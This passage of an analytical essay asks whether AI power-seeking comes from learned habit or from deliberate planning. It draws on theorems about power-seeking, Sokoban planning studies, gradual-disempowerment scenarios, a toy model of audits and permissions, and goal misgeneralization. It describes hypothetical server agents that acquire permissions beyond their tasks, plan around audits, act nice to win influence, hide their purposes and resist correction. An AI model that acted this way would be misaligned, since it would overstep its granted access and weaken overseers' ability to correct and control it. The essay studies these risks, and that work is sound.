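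He was equally unimpressed by the idea that parts of the network want power for its own sake. He argued that any agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. One could say that a muscle "intrinsically" wants to contract when a nerve tells it to, but the movement still serves the person's purpose.

Turner replied, in another commenter's paraphrase, that Gwern had the point backwards. In Turner's view, the whole system has an intrinsic desire for power, and the circuits are the machinery that produces it, rather than small agents with desires of their own. The circuits simply produce power-seeking and don't carry it out as part of some larger plan.

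Another reader, who also thought the drive still sounded instrumental, suggested that it might differ because power has worked so often that the system leans towards it even when something else would work better. The dispute then becomes one about behaviour. An agent that buys spare capacity as insurance should buy less when the hardware is reliable or capacity is expensive, while an agent with Turner's bias should keep buying more than it needs.

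The two accounts predict much the same behaviour on ordinary jobs. Turner predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar settings without a larger plan. Gwern replied that he would expect both from any flexible, intelligent agent, and that both seemed true already. He is right that testing these predictions would not favour either account.

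In a devaluation test, which makes the power useless, a prudent agent should stop asking for it, while an agent with an intrinsic drive may not. But Gwern could reply that an agent might also keep asking out of a habit that training stored because it was useful on average. In that case, Gwern would be right about where the drive comes from and Turner would be right about why it matters, because an inclination that began as a means can behave like an end once the agent stops checking whether it serves its purpose.

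Researchers might also look inside the system. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that values its continued operation for its own sake can behave just like one that values it as a means. The study therefore compared the agents' internal states using entanglement entropy, a measure from quantum physics of how closely the parts of a system are linked. The method distinguished the two kinds of agent with 100% accuracy, but the tests took place in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares, and the experimenters already knew the agents' objectives. The result suggests that the distinction can be real even when it doesn't show in behaviour, though the method is far from being a test for a language model that runs servers.

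### Danger without a planner

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that heuristics alone could be dangerous because an agent can be less than ideally rational and still be sensitive to what is useful. Training selects useful heuristics, and power is useful, so some of the selected heuristics may well be dangerous. As a possible human example, they suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Some might do so because they have learned a rule that power over others is good for their personal goals, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that such people might equally be acting on a plan.

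This is plausible for the small gains that training rewards, but less clear for large ones. Requesting permissions was useful in training, so a heuristic for requesting them survived, but the server agent had no chance to learn whether taking over the company was useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss systems that surpass people at virtually every kind of thinking. Heuristics in such a system might be broad enough to extend from small gains to large ones, but whether they would be is an empirical question.

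Proponents of this view also appeal to a theorem by Turner and colleagues that seeking power tends to be optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of rearranging which states earn which rewards, at least as many favour an action that leaves more options open as favour the alternative. In many environments, shutdown is a single state with no way out, while staying on leads to many possible end states, so most rearrangements put the best reward somewhere other than shutdown. However, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and their proof covers only environments with a finite number of states.

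*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that are not optimal. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. A simple decision rule scores each ending and picks the highest. If the ghost scores 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, Pac-Man dies. Swapping the ghost's score with the cherry's sends him to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's sends him to the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three scores, he dies in two and survives in four.

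Turner and Tadepalli call a rule like this retargetable, because changing its settings redirects it from one kind of outcome to another. In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the settings. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, with no rearrangement counted twice. The theorem then states that, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

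(number favouring B) ≥ n × (number favouring A)

For Pac-Man, A is the ghost, B is the two fruits, and n is 2. Reaching B requires staying alive, which keeps more options open, so most settings produce power-seeking.

The proof does not require a planner. It would also apply to a six-position dial that sent Pac-Man to the ghost in one position and to the fruit in the other five, or to a procedure that chose an ending at random. It would not apply to a rule that always sends him to the ghost, because no setting can redirect that rule.

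For a trained agent, retargetability is a property of the training process, which can be retargeted by changing the reward function. The resulting policy could be entirely habitual. Suppose a company can train the same network for any of a hundred jobs by changing the reward, and ninety of those jobs need administrator rights. Most of the hundred rewards will then produce an agent that acquires the rights, whether by planning or by reflex.

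Changing the reward changes what an agent learns to do only if the training algorithm is good enough. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing video games, explored too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could produce an agent that left it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable.

Their theorem gives proponents of the reflexive position a reason to expect power-seeking from many different rewards, but it doesn't establish what any one trained agent will do in a new situation. It also matters whether the settings redirect an agent's immediate actions or the final outcomes. Suppose that the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless he climbs down the ladder. A rule that is retargetable across his five immediate actions will, under most settings, pick one of the other four, and he will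 die. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes. Their theorem doesn't require planning, but when they speculate about how real agents might come to seek power over the world, they describe something much like it: agents that pursue internal goals using a model of their environment.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that all of this still falls well short of a reason to fear catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims:

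- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

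Power can be useful to an agent without the agent seeking it. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent that does seek power may not seek it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

He thinks that counting reward functions does not close these gaps. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, 18 of the 24 ways of arranging the four values would make a crime his top choice, yet he would be no more likely to commit one. His likely behaviour depends on which values he could easily have ended up with, and the theorem on optimal policies does not model how agents acquire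 values.

Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to manipulate. One can replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions then favour going there, which would make the danger easy to fix. One could object that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland much like shutdown, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

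The objection is weaker against Turner's argument about intrinsic power-seeking, which relies on the claim that power helps with many of the tasks companies actually train agents to do, not on counting imaginary rewards. If seeking power helps an agent complete those tasks, reinforcement can train it to seek power without first judging whether it should. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he weighs the money against other things he values, whereas the reflexive server agent weighs nothing when it files a request. Training could still restrain the agent by penalising needless requests, but the restraint would have to be part of what it learned.

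It is much harder to show that power-seeking would reach a catastrophic degree if it came from habit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that extreme amounts of power would serve a goal such as maximising pleasure better than moderate amounts, because the goal sets no limit on how much is enough. This helps explain why a planner with an open-ended goal might go to extremes. A habit of requesting permissions has no such goal behind it, and Turner has not shown that the habit would lead an AI to copy itself across the internet.

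However, the reflexive position doesn't need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if small gains add up. Thorstad's claim is about what agents would pursue, but a thousand agents that each pursue slightly too much access might leave people without control even though none of them pursued that outcome.

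## The case that capable systems combine the two

A capable system may well be both reflexive and deliberate. People who argue about whether the reflexive or the deliberate server agent is more dangerous usually treat them as two different machines, but such a system would not have that separation.

Carlsmith, whose estimate of catastrophic risk covers only systems that plan, says in a footnote about people that all complex thinking consists of many simple "if-then" steps. This includes planning a trip to New York, even though that seems different from pulling your hand away from a hot stove, which seems to be a reflex, a simple if-then rule in the nervous system. Calling a behaviour a heuristic therefore doesn't settle whether it amounts to planning.

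Carlsmith's own test is whether the steps together come close enough to predicting the results of various actions and choosing an action with a good result. A system can pass this test even if none of its parts plans, and even if it plans only some of the time. He counts AlphaGo as a planner but is unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but it may not represent where they lead.

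### A planner that nobody designed

Reinforcement learning can produce a planner even when nobody builds one in. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in model of how the game works, yet it learned to solve 97.3% of puzzles it had not seen before.

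A network might manage this with many clever habits. Before calling it planning, Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The researchers scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Across the four directions, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.84 for the player's moves and 0.80 to 0.93 for the boxes. Probes given the same square of the board instead of the network's activity scored 0 to 0.31, and those also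 given the neighbouring squares scored 0.33 to 0.42.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because much of it consists of examples. In some of them, the network started with a short route to a target and switched to a longer one when the short one proved impossible. The researchers also measured how well the plans they read from the network predicted what the player later did. The predictions improved when they made the player stand still for the first five steps, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

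To check that the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never use, and to point it towards the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the layer they altered, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34%.

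Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how another network of the same design plans, and found a few simple local rules. One rule extends a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can replace it. When two paths for a box conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Each rule is about as simple as the stove reflex, but together they search for a route, much as Carlsmith's footnote would suggest.

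The network stores its information in 96 channels, 59 of which hold paths. Erasing what the path channels had stored cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%.

Neither study tested a language model. The Sokoban network's memory has a cell for every square of the board, which suits it to representing a route, but a server agent's work has no such grid. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other type of network and one other game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise for a goal. The Sokoban network planned only how to push boxes, so it is not evidence that training produces plans for gaining power.

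The studies show that a company cannot assume its server agent runs on habit just because nobody built a planner into it. A language model can plan in its chain of thought, whether or not the network also plans internally.

### Four server agents

Besides the purely reflexive server agent and the purely deliberate one, there are two mixtures of habit and planning to consider.

A system can combine the two by forming an aim out of habit and then planning how to achieve it. For example, starting a job triggers an urge to get wider access, and the agent then works out how to get it. If the company removes the form for requesting access, the agent compares the other routes and picks the one most likely to work. Turner's strong form of power-seeking, in which a system justifies copying itself as a service to the user, fits this description. Such an agent may still lack much of what Carlsmith requires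 for a takeover. Although the urge returns with each new job, it fades when the job ends, so the agent has no reason to carry a plan over to the next one.

In the other mixture, the agent notices the habit while planning and restrains it. It starts to draft a request for administrator rights, sees that clearing a disk doesn't need them, and deletes the draft. People also restrain their habits this way, but sometimes fail. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who quickly turns onto the usual road despite knowing that construction has blocked it. A server agent might slip similarly if the company shortened the agent's chain of thought to save money.

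The five questions about danger have different answers for each agent. These answers follow from how the agents work, not from experiments.

| | Habit alone | Planning alone | Habit sets the aim, planning finds the means | Planning restrains the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it seek power? | On nearly every job | When it foresees a use | On nearly every job | When the restraint fails |
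| How much can it gain? | Whatever the form grants, added up over time | As much as its aim calls for | Whatever its planning can reach, with no natural stopping point | Little |
| How visible is it? | Single requests look ordinary, but their number stands out | It acts rarely and may hide its purpose | It uses varied routes and gives plausible reasons | The habit may show only in abandoned drafts |
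| How easily can people correct it? | It doesn't resist, but it asks again until retraining removes the habit | Easily if its aim is modest; otherwise it may resist | Closing one route may send it to another | Easily, but the habit remains and may return |
| Does it respond to incentives? | Hardly, without retraining | Yes, and it may wait for an audit to end | It changes its methods but keeps its aim | Yes, while restraint still serves its aims |

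Adding planning to a power-seeking habit can therefore make it more or less dangerous. An agent that uses planning to further the habit seeks power as often as a reflexive agent and as resourcefully as a deliberate one, but the habit does very little harm if the agent uses planning to restrain it.

However, the value of restraint depends on the reason for it. An agent might delete its draft request for rights because the job doesn't need them. It might also do so because it has a larger aim and a needless request would attract attention, in which case it would look safer than it is.

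### How a habit gets into a plan

A habit can influence a plan by affecting which options the agent considers. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that the brain's planning process chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences. Within a sequence, each action follows the last without a separate decision. For the server agent, "get administrator rights, then start the job" might be one such sequence. The agent could then carefully plan the order of its jobs without separately considering whether to request administrator rights.

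An agent may also fail to think of an option. Suppose it thinks of three ways to do a job, and each has a 5% chance of being to work with the permissions it already has. On about 86% of jobs it will not consider that option, so it could choose perfectly among the three it did think of and still overreach.

Habit can also affect how the agent values its options. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a work on human behaviour, describes habits as cached values: the habit system stores the average reward that each action has brought. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead must estimate the value of what comes after, and it can use a stored value to do so. If wide access was associated with success in training, plans that end with wide access will score slightly higher, and the agent will choose them whenever the alternatives are otherwise about equal.

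The Sokoban network has biases of roughly this kind. Its rule for continuing a path in a straight line is stronger than its rule for turning, so it tends to turn only when it cannot go straight. It also favours short routes without measuring them, because paths grow only a few squares at a time and a shorter one usually connects to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network does plan, but learned shortcuts inside the planning affect which plan it picks.

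Habit may influence the reasons an agent gives, though this is more speculative. If a language model already tends to seek wider access, its chain of thought may be accurate about how to get it but wrong about why the model is seeking it. If the agent requests database rights and gives a migration as the reason, the company could cancel the migration and see whether the agent gives a new reason for the request.

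### Reasoning done in advance

A habit can also contain the results of earlier reasoning. Redwood Research makes this point about a system that seeks the highest return on each action. In basic policy-gradient training, an action's return determines how strongly training reinforces it. The return is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

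Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a permission request gives the server agent a reward of −0.1. On database jobs, asking leads to success two steps later, with a reward of 1, while not asking leads to failure, with a reward of 0. The return from asking is −0.1 + 0.81 = 0.71, which is better than the return of 0 from not asking.

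The agent could do this calculation on every database job. But the answer is always the same, so training can store it as a rule to ask whenever the job involves a database. This is what Redwood means when it says a system can cache most of its reasoning. Redwood finds this kind of return-seeking somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because that leaves little room for computation.

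The stored rule and the calculation give different results once circumstances change. If the penalty for a request rises to 1, the return from asking falls to −0.19. An agent that calculates the return stops asking at once, while an agent with the stored rule keeps asking until further training changes the rule. An agent could also store part of the reasoning, remembering that requests help on database jobs but checking the penalty each time. It would be hard to call such an agent purely reflexive or deliberate.

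Brain research has also moved toward combining the two. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes an influential theory in which planning and habit are separate controllers, and whichever is less uncertain takes control. That tends to be planning at first and habit after more experience. Later work combines them into a continuum or a hierarchy. If something similar happens in AI systems, a request for permissions that was deliberate early in training could be reflexive by the end. Someone reading the chain of thought would then find no reasoning about permissions, even though the habit came from reasoning the agent once did.

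### Whether the pure cases still matter

Even if capable systems combine the two, one could object that the pure cases still matter because each calls for different safeguards. A company can weaken a habit of filing needless requests by penalising them in training, and can limit the damage by letting permissions expire after each job. An agent that plans around audits may require unpredictable audits and fewer alternative routes to access. A company that knows only that its agent combines both tendencies will not know which safeguards to pay for.

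The distinction also helps to predict behaviour. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, a tentative forum post, argues that a system that optimises for a goal will keep doing so in unfamiliar situations, perhaps catastrophically, while one that doesn't may simply break. But the post questions whether optimisation is all-or-nothing, and suggests that a network may optimise on some inputs and not on others.

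Defenders of the combined view can reply that safeguards should target the processes inside a system, and that each safeguard has to work when both processes are present. Letting permissions expire works well against habit alone. But if habit sets the aim and planning finds the means, the agent might schedule a task that renews its permissions. Penalising requests might weaken the habit, or it might teach the agent to get access without filing a request. A company that tested each safeguard only on systems with one of the two processes would miss these failures.

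This reply keeps the distinction between habit and planning but applies it to parts of a system. In the Sokoban network, researchers could find and disable the channels that held plans. It is unclear whether anyone could do the same for a language model that runs servers. A company that can't do this would benefit from testing its safeguards against an agent whose planning serves its habit. Safeguards that stop that agent should also stop one acting from habit alone, but they may not stop a planner with long-range aims.

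## Whether people can lose control without anyone planning it

Habits alone cannot produce a takeover, so if people can lose control only through a takeover, habits matter little unless they help a planner. But people might also lose control through gradual accumulation, in which AI systems' share of control grows through many small gains, none of them decisive. In that case, habits may matter more than plans because they produce small gains so often.

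People can delegate work to AI without losing control. A company that lets an agent run its servers still has control if it can overrule the agent, replace it, or go back to doing the work itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar standard to humanity as a whole. Handing over decisions becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both their meaningful influence and any realistic way of getting it back. Anyone who thinks this could happen without anyone planning it therefore has to explain both why AI systems' share of control would grow and why people could not reverse the growth.

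### Disruptions that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is an imaginary superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make more of them. In accumulative risk, AI systems cause many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

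Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

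None of this requires AI systems to seek power. People do much of the damage using AI as a tool, and the damage makes society more fragile rather than adding to what AI systems hold. Kasirzadeh describes a collapse that nobody needs to have planned, although somebody presumably planned the attack on the grids. She gives no particular role to a habit of acquiring power. The reflexive server agent would matter here only as one more weak point, because anyone who stole its password would get everything it had gathered.

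Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Interconnection explains well why a collapse would spread, but less clearly why the survivors could never rebuild.

### Institutions that stop needing people

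*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions have always needed people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn money by doing useful work, and companies produce what those people want to buy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

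If AI systems did most of this work, people would be needed less. Money would no longer flow mainly to workers, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, just as governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens. Automated security forces would be less likely than human ones to refuse an order. In culture, harmful ideologies have always needed living human followers, which limited the harm they could do, but AI systems could keep an ideology going without them.

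People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by voting for a state income when wages fall. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could just move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it for their income, which would shift leverage from them to the state. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation would have the money and the motive to lobby for more of it.

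People could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen without AI systems even acting as agents, simply because people and institutions follow their local incentives. Each system could be doing exactly what its users asked. For example, a server agent might never request a permission it does not need, and its company might still put it in charge of the whole network and lay off the engineers to save money. After some years, nobody would be left who could run the servers without it.

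*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents rather than one.

This supports the fear of habitual power-seeking less than it might seem to. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can lose control without any agent planning to take it. But if control can pass to agents that don't seek power at all, the habit isn't necessary either, and removing it would not prevent the loss. The habit could still make the loss worse, because agents would take more control than people had decided to give them.

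### Patterns that spread

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong. In one, machine learning makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers. AI systems keep getting better at pursuing measurable goals, until human reasoning has little effect on where society is going. The systems only need to be very good at pursuing simple goals and need not want influence, although their combined efforts eventually work against large-scale attempts to fix the problem.

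Christiano's other story is about patterns that expand their own influence. His examples from outside AI are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. In a large system, such a pattern tends to gain influence and can come to dominate, unless it faces competition or people suppress it. AI training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that sought influence would also score well, because doing the job well is a good way to get influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such policies, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

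In this second story the AI systems do have to seek power, but they could begin reflexively. Suppose a company tests two server agents, and the one that asks for wide permissions finishes slightly more jobs. The company copies that agent, and the habit spreads, although neither the company nor the agent chose to spread it. Redwood Research describes similar selection inside a single system.

But although habit could explain how influence-seeking spreads in Christiano's scenario, its later stages require deliberate power-seeking. The influence-seekers soon understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, the influence-seekers deliberately act nice, and they may eventually outthink any system that people build to suppress them. Once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together,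 the influence-seekers would have less reason to cooperate and would stop behaving as intended.

### An illustration with numbers

Whether small gains in power keep adding up depends on how fast people take them back. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a company's systems have 10,000 permissions. Its agents make 1,000 decisions a week, and each decision has a 2% chance of gaining them a permission that nobody meant them to keep. On average, they gain 20 permissions a week. If nobody took any back, the agents would hold all 10,000 after 500 weeks, a little under ten years.

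Now suppose that auditors take back a fixed fraction r of the agents' holdings each week. If s is the share of all permissions that the agents hold, the weekly change is

Δs = 0.002 − r·s

The share stops growing when the gains equal the losses, at s = 0.002/r. If r is 1%, the share levels off at 20%. At that point the agents hold 2,000 permissions, and the auditors remove 20 a week, as many as the agents gain. If r is 0.4%, the share rises toward 50% and passes 30% after about 229 weeks, or nearly four and a half years. So even a persistent habit doesn't lead to total control as long as the audits keep up.

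The audits may weaken, however, as the company comes to depend on its agents. It might employ fewer auditors, or let agents do some of the auditing. Suppose the take-back rate is 0.01 × (1 − s), which is 1% when the agents hold nothing and zero when they hold everything. Then

Δs = 0.002 − 0.01·s·(1 − s)

The agents' share now settles near 28%. But the auditors can remove at most 0.25% of the total in a week, when the agents hold half of it. If each decision has a 2.6% chance of a gain instead of 2%, the agents gain 0.26% of the total a week. That is more than the auditors can remove at any level, so the agents' share rises until they hold everything. This would take a little over 50 years, so people would have plenty of time to notice. The share would spend about 30 of those years between 40% and 60%, where the auditors remove almost as much as the agents gain.

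A sudden shock could do the same thing faster. With a 2% chance of a gain, the share normally settles near 28%. But if a merger handed the agents another network and pushed their share above about 72%, the auditors would fall behind and the share would keep rising. With a 2.4% chance, the share settles at 40% and the threshold for this runaway growth drops to 60%. The safety margin shrinks from about 45 percentage points to 20, although the share would look stable to a visitor in both cases. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which small changes weaken a system's resilience until a trigger causes it to collapse.

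These results are sensitive to the model's assumptions, particularly that agents find new permissions as easily when they hold 60% of them as when they hold 6%. If their gains were instead proportional to the permissions they didn't yet hold, a 2.6% chance would lead to a stable share of 26%, even with weakening audits. The chance would have to exceed 10% for the agents to end up with every permission.

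The model also treats all permissions as equal, although some are worth far more than others. It doesn't allow for someone becoming alarmed when the agents' share reaches 30% and ordering permissions to be revoked, and it leaves out what the agents do with their permissions. Unlike money, a permission can belong to an agent and an engineer at the same time. Even if the agents held every permission, the engineers would keep control for as long as they could use their own permissions to revoke the agents'.

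### Many copies of one model

The model adds up the agents' gains as if they all contributed to the same outcome. This could happen without the agents communicating if they were copies of one language model, because copies have the same weights and therefore the same tendencies.

Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions, each of which leaves them with either one permission too many or one too few. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, they mostly cancel out, and the typical net error is √10,000, or 100 permissions either way. But if all the agents are copies of a model that takes one too many 52% of the time, the expected excess is 10,000 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 400 permissions.

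Over a million decisions, the independent errors would typically add up to a net of about 1,000 permissions, and the shared bias to 40,000. The net total from independent errors grows with the square root of the number of decisions, while the total from a shared bias grows in proportion to that number, so even a slight bias eventually exceeds the independent errors. Models from different developers could share a bias if similar training had rewarded it.

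Copies of an AI can each gain power without gaining it as a group. If a thousand companies each have a copy that holds a fifth of that company's permissions, no single agent holds a fifth of all the companies' permissions. The copies would have to coordinate to use their permissions for a common purpose.

Copies of a model could still fail together without coordinating. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions depend on shared models, failures may become correlated. A faulty update could make every copy misbehave on the same day, each with all the access it had gathered by then. But a shared bias may be easier to spot in logs than a thousand different ones, and a developer can correct every copy by retraining one model and replacing the old version.

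### Whether anything would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but he expects that people would interpret what was happening, organise and change society's course. In the permissions example, somebody would notice the agents' growing share and order stricter audits.

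This criticism of the scenarios' emphasis is fair but overstated. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account this leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues directly ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people may not manage to, because companies that keep strict human oversight will lose out to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict, and he does not claim that resistance would make the transition safe.

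Rivals can limit a particular agent without limiting AI systems as a whole. When two companies' agents compete for the same computing capacity, one gains only what the other loses, so their combined share stays the same. Budgets are more effective at limiting how much money and computing power AI systems use, because somebody has to pay the bills, but they do little to limit permissions, which cost almost nothing to grant.

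Perhaps a better reason for calm is that an agent that gains power out of habit doesn't use or defend it. If an auditor revokes the reflexive server agent's extra permissions, it just asks for them again on the next job. People have hardly lost control if they can take the permissions back whenever they like.

The company's dependence may protect the agent's gains even if the agent doesn't, but only when those gains are permissions that the agent uses. An engineer might revoke one and stop the payroll system, and after a few such accidents the company might give up revoking permissions. It can revoke unused permissions without breaking anything, as long as it knows which ones they are. Dependence comes mainly from the useful work that Kulveit and colleagues describe, not from needless requests. The habit is more worrying when the agent uses its gains straight away, for example if it gets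 used to making decisions that it once referred to an engineer.

Other systems or people could also use what a reflexive agent has gathered. In Carlsmith's comparison of incentives, a planner attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is high enough. That chance improves if the planner can seize the accounts of agents that already have wide access. Carlsmith also allows that a takeover might begin with AI systems that seek only somewhat more freedom or resources, though he expects them to aim at takeover directly at some point. Even people who fear only takeovers therefore have a reason to care about habitual power-seeking, since it can make a later takeover easier.

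Some people think that AI systems could acquire power peacefully without doing much harm. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay on the conditions for takeover, one reader argued that an AI system might do better by trading, compromising and getting very rich within the law than by trying to take everything. The reader noted that people already live among others who don't fully share their values but haven't violently disempowered them. The reader conceded that this argument did not address the possibility that people would lawfully and voluntarily hand over control over time. Another reader replied that a lawful process could still be involuntary or harmful, since AI systems might find a legal way to build factories that boil the oceans.

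The reassuring argument also depends on AI systems weighing drawbacks against benefits, which a reflexive agent doesn't do. Something else, such as training or audits, would have to limit that agent.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, which is milder, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the absolute kind, they may struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss. Someone who cares mostly about living standards might disagree, and as with Thorstad's point about agents that seek only a moderate amount of power, much depends on how far the process goes.

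Whether people have lost control also depends on whether they could still take it back. A company could test this by suspending its server agent for a day and seeing whether the engineers can keep everything running without it.

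## How well learned habits work in new situations

Small gains from a habit keep adding up only if the habit survives changes in the agent's surroundings. People who think habits are fairly harmless often doubt that it would. Redwood Research suspected that rote behaviour would be coherent only in the settings where people usually deploy a system. A server agent that has only learned to fill in one form, for example, seems easy to defeat because the company can change the form.

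A habit can fail in two ways, however, and only one makes the agent safer. If the company replaces its form with a new approval system, the agent may go on filling in the old form, which no longer gains it power. But suppose the company keeps the form and redesigns its server jobs so that none needs wide permissions. The agent keeps asking for them and the engineers keep approving, so the agent goes on gaining power that its work no longer requires. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* mentions a plant with the same problem, a cactus that still grows spines in a greenhouse, where it has no animals to deter.

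An agent that is too inflexible to adapt to a new approval system also can't adapt when it no longer needs approval. Inflexibility therefore makes a habit of seeking power less dangerous when a change blocks the route to power, but not when the change removes only the reason for wanting it, because the agent keeps seeking power anyway.

### Keys and chests

In the best-known experiment on the second failure, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent to play a simple video game in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by touching it and opened a chest by touching it while holding a key, which used up the key. It earned a reward only for opening chests.

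The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. It was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and its average reward was much lower than in training. It did open chests, although Thorstad's summary of the experiment implies that it ignored them altogether. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected.

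*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the game, shows why training could not reveal the problem. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests, although it collects some keys earlier than it should. The same agent makes long detours for keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, even though at least seven of the keys have no chest to open.

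This is a small model of reflexive acquisition. Like the server agent's permissions, keys gave no reward until the agent used them, and training barely distinguished collecting the keys it needed from collecting any keys. But the model leaves out accumulation, because a maze contains a fixed number of keys and holding one does not make the next easier to get, whereas administrator rights can be used to gain more rights.

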